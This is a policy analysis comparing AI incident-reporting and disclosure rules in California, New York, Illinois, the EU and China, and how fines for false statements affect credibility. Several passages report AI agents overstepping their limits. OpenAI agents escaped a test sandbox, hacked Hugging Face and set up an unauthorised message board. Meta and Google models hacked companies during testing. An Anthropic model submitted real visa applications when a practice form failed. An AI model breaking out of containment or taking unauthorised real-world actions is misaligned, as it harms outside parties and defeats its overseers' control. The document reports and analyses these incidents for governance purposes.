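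1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

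OpenAI lost control of its models, but there were no reported deaths or injuries, which rules out the first and third. The second covers events like an autonomous cyberattack, but nobody reported anything close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Only the fourth mentions evaluations. It covers deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, but excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed a test of hacking ability and, according to KQED, had told the models to hack but not to leave the sandbox, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply.

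Whether the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI is harder to determine. A model can defeat a company's security by exploiting a software flaw without deceiving anyone, so officials had reasonable grounds to decide that the incident didn't count. The unauthorised message board strengthens the case that it did. Either way, SB 53 doesn't exempt everything that happens during a test. If a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring during an ordinary test of its coding skills, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it.

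Another press summary overstates the scope of the duty. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that developers generally have to report a loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages". Financial damage doesn't count unless it reaches the billion-dollar threshold. Lawmakers narrowed some of the earlier bill's incident categories to cases of actual harm.

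Even if the break-in had been reportable in California, OpenAI's report would have gone to the state in confidence. Foreign governments learned about it from the announcement by the victim, Hugging Face, and from what OpenAI then chose to publish. (OpenAI also notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that EU law required a report.) In this case, voluntary disclosure informed foreign governments better than California's mandate, but OpenAI made its announcement after Hugging Face had revealed the attack. It might have disclosed less about an escape that nobody else had noticed.

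KQED warned at the time that silence from companies such as Meta and Google didn't mean they had had no similar incidents. CNN reported in August that Meta had had one (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and the Indian Express reported in September that Google had too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). An official who had taken the two companies' silence in July to mean they had had no incidents would have been wrong about both.

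Less dramatic incidents can also fall outside the duty. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had asked to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Nobody was hurt and the department processed none of the applications, so SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report.

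### California has not yet closed the gap

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. A month after the break-in, it asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and by strengthening cybersecurity requirements. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the new rules could hold back competitors less able to afford them. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had already caused great cost and delay, so a law imposing similar costs on everyone else would probably add little to its own burden. The request is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI is careful, though it may still be good advice.

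On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months. He wanted them to consider, among other things, a wider definition of critical safety incidents. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition should cover.

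The recommendations, released in November, include wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

California therefore appears to have left SB 53 itself unamended in 2026. Lawmakers finished their session on 31 August, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the bills that Newsom signed by the 30 September deadline, highlights two new laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. If either had widened the definition of an incident, the state would have had little reason to propose widening it in November. The Department of Technology's annual review won't fix this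 either, because it covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers. (The state has meanwhile sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the break-in, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports.)

The federal government has started to ask for incident reports too. A White House task force declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. The guidance federal agencies published the same month is voluntary, as Hoefer points out. If the federal government adopts rules at least as strict as California's, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with those instead of its own. Developers could then stop reporting incidents to California and report them to the federal government, whose armed forces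 most concern America's rivals.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed California's model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a think tank usually wary of regulation, finds that all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too quickly for more prescriptive rules to keep up.

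New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California. They must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is also California's maximum.

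The main practical difference is how quickly developers must report. If a developer discovered an incident on 1 March that counted under both laws, it would have to tell New York by about 4 March but could wait until 16 March to tell California. The shorter deadline could matter a great deal if a model is still attacking computers in other countries, but only if New York warns those countries.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

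With three states involved, foreign governments should be a little less dependent on California's attorney general. A developer that neglects its duties in California may also be breaking New York's law, and New York can act even if California does not. But this won't reassure a government that distrusts American enforcement in general.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticises state laws for not specifying what investigation should follow an incident report or what evidence the developer must keep. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could complete the form in a paragraph without explaining why its model did what it did.

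## What the European Union requires of foreign and domestic developers

SB 53 leaves foreign governments dependent on officials in California. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market answers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, wherever the company has its headquarters. For OpenAI or Alibaba, the authority asking the questions is a foreign one, which can demand information and impose fines without help from Washington or Beijing. (For Mistral, which is French, the Commission is the home authority.)

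### Who must answer to the Commission

Before a developer from outside the EU puts a model on the market, it must appoint a representative inside the EU. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, the representative must check that the developer has met its duties, keep the technical documentation for ten years, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on a reasoned request. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The Office might therefore get a warning from someone close to the company, although a representative who depends on the company's fees may be slow to suspect a breach.

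Developers of all general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, notes that the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a well-funded company with few customers is not exempt.

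Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including risks from the model's development;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

The European Commission's help desk for the Act says that developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office may therefore hear about a model well before its release.

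The Act also covers more dangers than SB 53. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. There is no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, so a $900 million attack on European banks would very probably count.

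### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act says little about what a risk assessment should contain. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill this in, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. It asks them for three main documents:

| Document | Main contents | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
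|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the developer assesses risk, how much risk it will accept, its safeguards and who is responsible for them | Within five business days of the developer confirming it, which must happen at least two weeks before release | A summary, if necessary |
| Model report | What the model can do, test results, safeguards, outside evaluations and the reasons for going ahead | By the time of release, with up to 15 business days' grace in some cases | A summary, if necessary |
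| Serious-incident report | The harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the developer's response and the root cause | First report within 2 to 15 days | Nothing |

Developers review the framework at least once a year and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The model report is the most demanding of the three. The developer has to justify its decision to go ahead and name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which officials can check later. The developer also has to include random samples of inputs and outputs from its tests, so it can't show only the favorable ones.

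The report must describe how the developer uses the model internally, including to build or oversee other models. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what to disclose about internal use. One developer could therefore describe it in far more detail than another.

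The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California's form has no field for a root cause.

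Most of this information stays with the AI Office. Companies that follow the Code publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential material. The Commission may share this material with regulators outside the EU only under confidentiality arrangements. A Brazilian official may therefore get a short summary of a report that the AI Office holds in full.

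The AI Office's copy of a model report can also have gaps, because the Code lets a developer make redactions required by the national security laws that apply to it. If American law forbade OpenAI from describing a capability to foreigners, OpenAI could leave that capability out of the report. A developer's home government therefore keeps some control even over disclosures that a foreign authority demands directly.

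### Who signed the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies either way. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Code creates no new binding obligations and serves as guidance on meeting existing ones. Signing mainly affects how a company proves compliance with the Act. Signatories can point to the Code, while other companies must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

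Following the Code does not guarantee that a company will be found compliant, because the Act reserves its formal presumption of compliance for companies that follow official European standards. However, the Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. When the first 26 companies joined, Kroet (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the best-known Chinese developers, aren't on the list either, though they may simply never have sent in the form.

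Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company is careful, because it adds little to what the company already has to do. Meta's refusal to sign is also weak evidence that its models are dangerous, since Meta may prefer to show in its own way that it complies with the law. The Code is more useful to officials as a common outline, which lets them compare one signatory's report with another's.

### The price of an incomplete answer

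The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies' behaviour in between suggests that a legal duty without penalties is not enough to secure adequate disclosure. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none.

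The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

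Article 101 of the Act allows these fines when a developer intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. California's false-statement rule doesn't mention incomplete information. Because the EU rule does, the Commission has a reason to trust answers that it would otherwise have to treat as selective. But the rule applies only to what developers tell the Commission, so it gives no such assurance to officials elsewhere who read a company's blog.

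The Commission can also test developers' claims. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to a model's weights and source code, the computers that run it, and everything the developer's employees can use. The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so the developer can't learn which weaknesses they are looking for. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

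The Commission could also examine versions of a model that the public can't use. If a developer stated that its model, before safety training, couldn't help build a biological weapon, the Commission could ask for that version and test the claim. In an emergency, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if it has found apparent evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the Act, left these rules largely unchanged but postponed separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* observed during the negotiations that this delay would not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

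The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These should include ChatGPT. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, such as systems for law enforcement and border management.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

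Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so a request doesn't necessarily mean officials suspect anything. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright.

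In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of the report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

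This is rare direct evidence of how a foreign authority reacts to voluntary disclosures. The AI Office wanted more than the companies had chosen to give, but this doesn't mean it thought they were lying. OpenAI released its full report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, two days after the first batch of requests went out. If OpenAI's request was in that batch, the Office sent it before the full report was public.

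By early December, the Commission had announced no fine and no finding that either company had broken the Act.

### Models that never reach the market

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the attack. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides from Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company had put into service. A Commission official replied that the AI Office wouldn't police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

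The wording of the Act favours Scannell. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but OpenAI had meant to keep its test away from the real world, so that limit helps the Commission less than it might seem to.

The Commission would have a better case if any of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, because OpenAI would then have had a duty to reduce that model's risks. OpenAI notified the EU anyway, and Herbosch thinks it had to. Other developers might not volunteer a report while the law remains uncertain.

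A model that only a company's own staff use can still count as being on the market. It generally does if the developer builds it into an AI system of its own and puts that system into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for some purely internal uses, but systemic-risk models don't qualify for it.

The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, including the company's own use there. If OpenAI's researchers used an unreleased model in San Francisco for six months, the AI Office would have a weak basis for demanding a model report, although California would still get its quarterly summaries. The Office would have a stronger basis if staff in a European office also used the model.

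Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, calls the exclusion of unreleased models a structural loophole. It still advises Chinese developers to build compliance into training and testing, predicting that regulators will extend their rules to those stages. Chinese companies that stay out of the European market have no duty to follow this advice.

A company that releases a model for free as part of its business can still be placing it on the EU market, and systemic-risk models get no exemption for being open source. But a recall order can't retrieve copies of the weights that Europeans have already downloaded.

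### Military use

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells a model to European businesses and also adapts it for the Pentagon or the Chinese army has to report on the commercial model but not on the military system. Foreign governments therefore learn as little about military use from the model report as from a Californian safety framework.

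### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe. In a report cited by Lawfare, the organisation Pour Demain considered the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

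Outside experts can make up some of the shortfall. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, after checking their ties to the developer over at least the previous year. It also has a Scientific Panel of 60 specialists, which it convened in October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Miles Brundage, who argued for credible signals of benign AI, is a member.

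At that meeting, experts warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. The Office can't request documents about incidents it doesn't know about, so it launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers. It is also still working out how to do some of its own testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts' advice on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models.

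A developer's home government can also obstruct access. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before August, at a time when the Commission couldn't yet compel it. CSIS recounts that on 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model. Euronews published *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) in September. The directive may explain some of the delay, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If the US imposed a similar ban while the Commission was demanding access under the Act, Anthropic would have to disobey one of them.

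## What China's filing system records and what outsiders can see

Chinese developers have to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, when they offer a chatbot to the public. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from November, reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed this filing by 31 October. The notice is public, but almost everything the companies submit stays with the regulator, as with the EU's confidential model reports.

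### Which services have to file

The duty to file depends on a service's audience rather than on how dangerous its model is. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could influence what large numbers of people think or do. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, who indicated that the duty covers ordinary chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products sold only to businesses. A start-up's chatbot may therefore need a filing, while a far more capable model used only by its developer's staff probably doesn't.

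English-language accounts often mix up three procedures:

| Procedure | What it covers | How officials check it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content | Mostly by checking that the documents are complete |
| Generative AI filing | Public services built on a model that has not been filed | Provincial and national officials review the documents and test the model |
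| Generative AI registration | Apps that call a model already on file | Local officials handle it, and the company needs no safety assessment report |

The algorithm filing came first. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by DigiChina, give companies ten working days after launch to submit their details, including a self-assessment. If the documents are complete, the regulator must accept the filing within 30 working days. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended the duty to companies that supply the technology behind such services, as the law firm Han Kun explains.

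The 2023 rules on generative AI require the same algorithm filing and a security assessment, so the written requirements changed little. But Bit Wise found that the CAC had also built a second, much harder procedure, in which officials test a model before the public can use it. One lawyer's explanation was that the practice had started first and formal law might follow.

### From application to filing number

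A guide from Guangzhou's city government sets out the steps for a generative AI filing:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares the documents, which include a safety assessment report, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It submits the documents along with test accounts.
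4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it isn't satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again.
5. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage has to start over.
6. A service that passes gets a filing number, which the CAC publishes.

The company has to supply test accounts both with and without its additional content moderation. Officials can therefore see what the model would produce if that moderation failed, which ordinary users can't.

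Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who did the testing. Some said provincial offices ran their own tests, and others said these offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations. The process could involve several rounds of retraining before officials were satisfied.

The number of filings is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 from that year. Another 497 services completed the process in the first ten months of 2026, including 133 in September and October, or more than two a day. In 2024, when the total was 190, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling to keep up. The CAC may have hired more testers since or made the reviews lighter, but a filing number doesn't show how thorough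 the review was.

### What the tests cover

CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is a translation of the national standard that supports the filing process. The standard took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
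| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 |

The company assembles at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out such content. At least 850 must cover the first two groups and at least 280 the other three. Testers then ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines model-generated content as the raw output, before any filtering, which makes the 90% threshold harder to meet.

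The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions have to cover topics such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to talk about politics.

The standard's 31 risks include no separate category for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. None of them concerns whether the model could break into a hospital's network, help a biologist make a pathogen or escape its developer's control, though a tester could file a question about bomb-making under terrorism or harm to health. The standard also calls for companies to check for hidden backdoors and malicious inputs, but these checks protect the model from attackers.

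Even a good set of questions about weapons would mostly measure whether the model refuses to answer. A model that refuses may still contain the information, and someone with its weights may be able to train it to answer.

The CAC doesn't publish what its own testers do, and they may go further than the standard. But everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be central to the testing. Enforcement seems to focus on content security too. The first phase of a CAC campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to a July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the head of the CAC is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

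### What outsiders can read

The best account of what the algorithm registry keeps private comes from its own user manual. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, compared the manual's screenshots with the first 30 entries that the CAC had published. A public entry was usually a single page with six short answers. The one for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, describes the ranking like this:

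(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du note that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this. The manual showed that companies also had to give the regulator much more:

| | Public | Submitted to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | The filing number and a short description of how the algorithm works, where the company uses it and why | Names and sources of training datasets, any use of biometric or other personal data, and the security self-assessment |
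| Generative AI filing | The fact that the service has completed its filing, and its number | The safety assessment report, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts |

They found no sign that the regulator gets the algorithm's code, and they couldn't tell how thorough the self-assessments were. The 2025 standard now gives outsiders a much better idea of what an assessment should contain, but the completed reports remain private. The 2022 rules require officials who take part in assessments to keep companies' commercial secrets confidential. Some criticism of this secrecy comes from inside China, where Liu Tianlong (2025), a researcher at a Chongqing law school, faults the algorithm registry for unclear filing requirements and for lacking a mechanism to make information public.

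Apps must display the name and number of the filed model they run on, so a foreign official can often use the public part of the filing records to trace an unfamiliar app to its developer. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* uses the registration data to map the country's AI industry.

A missing entry is harder to interpret. The CAC publishes only successful filings, and a company that doesn't pass can keep adjusting its model and trying again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the process, according to Bit Wise. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned a public launch. A model without an entry may have failed its tests, be waiting in the queue, or be in use only inside a company.

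### Severe risks in the newer standards

Chinese policy documents now cover severe risks more fully than the filing tests do. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee and its national emergency-response centre issued in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. The Asia Society describes it as the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks, since it covers cyber misuse, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework isn't binding, though it could foreshadow binding standards and perhaps binding regulations.

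Binding rules have changed much less. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but created no new legal requirements, and that guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. A later issue reports that the standards committee set up a working group on AI safety in 2026. The committee has also proposed standards for AI agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the same newsletter, finds that these standards mainly address near-term problems such as data leaks, with some limits on how independently an agent can act.

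One reason for the slow pace may be that influential Chinese experts don't consider loss of control urgent. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Others want to move faster. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent took part, but the report doesn't represent the views of their companies or the government.

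CAICT, a state-backed research institute, runs more relevant safety tests outside the filing system, which companies can sign up for. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's July 2025 assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. CAICT anonymises most of its reported results, so foreign officials may learn that a Chinese model was rated high risk without learning which one.

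Seventeen Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. China still relies heavily on voluntary cooperation for the most advanced models. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the filing standard, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that the rules don't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

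The balance has therefore shifted in guidance and research, but there is little sign of a shift in what a company must show to get a filing number. That could change, since China's main economic planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a general AI law.

### Penalties for false filings

A company that gets an algorithm filing by submitting false materials or hiding relevant facts can lose the filing and receive a warning or public criticism. In serious cases, the authorities must also suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is roughly $14,000, about one-seventieth of California's.

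The fine is trivial for a large developer. The main threat is losing the filing, because the developer can't lawfully offer the service to the Chinese public without it. The ban on hiding relevant circumstances also covers some omissions, as the EU's rule does.

These penalties come from the 2022 rules on algorithm filings. The 2023 rules on generative AI refer to the 2022 rules, but the tougher filing procedure developed through practice, so it's less clear how the penalties apply to a false answer in that process. The false-filing rule covers only what companies tell the Chinese regulator, not the technical reports they publish in English.

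### What prior approval proves

Other governments can arguably learn more about state control from a Chinese filing than from an American system card. The CAC can examine a chatbot before release and keep it from the Chinese public until the developer changes it. In the United States, SB 53 gives California no power to approve a release in advance, and federal testing is voluntary.

Some scholars doubt that the system is this strict. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang's finding, based on lawyers' accounts, that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan replied, in effect, that regulators had turned registration into licensing by refusing to accept filings until they were satisfied. They may partly be describing different procedures, since apps that call a filed model get lighter treatment. For new public chatbots, the interviews and the Guangzhou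 guide both support Sheehan's account.

Prior approval is good evidence that Beijing can control which AI services its public uses, and suggests that it could withdraw a dangerous chatbot from the Chinese market. It's much weaker evidence that Beijing would recognise the danger. The Asia Society finds that China, like the United States, has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

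A filing number is useful evidence about biological weapons risk only if a model that can help build such weapons is less likely to pass than one that can't. The published tests don't measure that ability, so both models should be about equally likely to pass, and a filing number should barely change officials' estimate of the risk.

The number may also refer to an older version of the model. Under the standard, the company should arrange another in-house assessment after a major update. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to the filing details of only one service, although developers presumably updated many more models.

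Foreigners also may not be using the product that the CAC examined. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas while they wait for approval at home. Other developers publish their model weights, which people abroad can run without the Chinese service's filters. But published weights also let a foreign government run its own tests for dangerous capabilities, and it would learn far more from those tests than from the filing number.

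## How penalties for false statements change what can be believed

Even a foreign government that can test a model itself has to rely on the company's statements about its security and about how often its agents have escaped during experiments. Those statements are more credible if the company would face penalties for lying.

### When a lie pays

Leaving conscience aside, a company gains by lying when

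B > p × F

where B is what the lie is worth to the company, p is the chance that someone catches the lie and the authorities punish it, and F is the penalty.

If a lie has a 10% chance of being caught and fined, the expected fine under California's $1 million ceiling is at most $100,000. Under the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover, the expected fine for a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion is up to $150 million. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the actual chance of a fine and regulators often fine companies less than the maximum.

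If a lie is worth $20 million to a company, a single $1 million fine can't deter it, even if punishment is certain. A $1.5 billion fine deters it once the probability of punishment exceeds about 1.3%.

The higher the expected cost of making a false statement, the more officials should believe a developer's claim. Suppose every careful developer truthfully claims to have tested its model, and careless developers would gain between nothing and $200 million by falsely claiming the same, with the gains spread evenly across that range. An expected cost of $100,000 deters one careless developer in 2,000, so officials who thought a developer was 50% likely to be careful should stay at about 50% after it makes the claim. An expected cost of $150 million deters three-quarters of careless developers. A careful developer is then four times as likely as a careless one to make the claim, so officials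 should raise their estimate to 80%.

Foreign governments can't simply apply the second figure to a claim on a company's website, though, because the EU's fine covers only what developers tell the Commission.

Fines are only part of what a company risks by lying. Private plaintiffs may sue a company caught lying, and it may lose customers, staff and government contracts. These losses can begin as soon as the lie is exposed, without a court ruling. If a lie has a 30% chance of exposure and exposure would cost the company $500 million in business, the expected loss is $150 million, and California's fine adds almost nothing to it.

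A company that lies in a disclosure risks its reputation whether the disclosure is voluntary or mandated. If that risk is the main deterrent, a law with small fines adds credibility mostly by making lies more likely to be exposed.

Executives may worry more about their own liability than about a fine the company pays. SB 53's fines apply to developers, but individuals can be liable under other laws. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses them of concealing serious risks posed by ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings.

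### How a lie comes to light

Before a company pays a fine for lying, someone has to discover the lie, and the authorities have to bring a case and win it. If the chances of these three steps are 40%, 50% and 50%, the company has a 10% chance of being fined. Doubling the chance of discovery would deter lying as much as doubling the fine.

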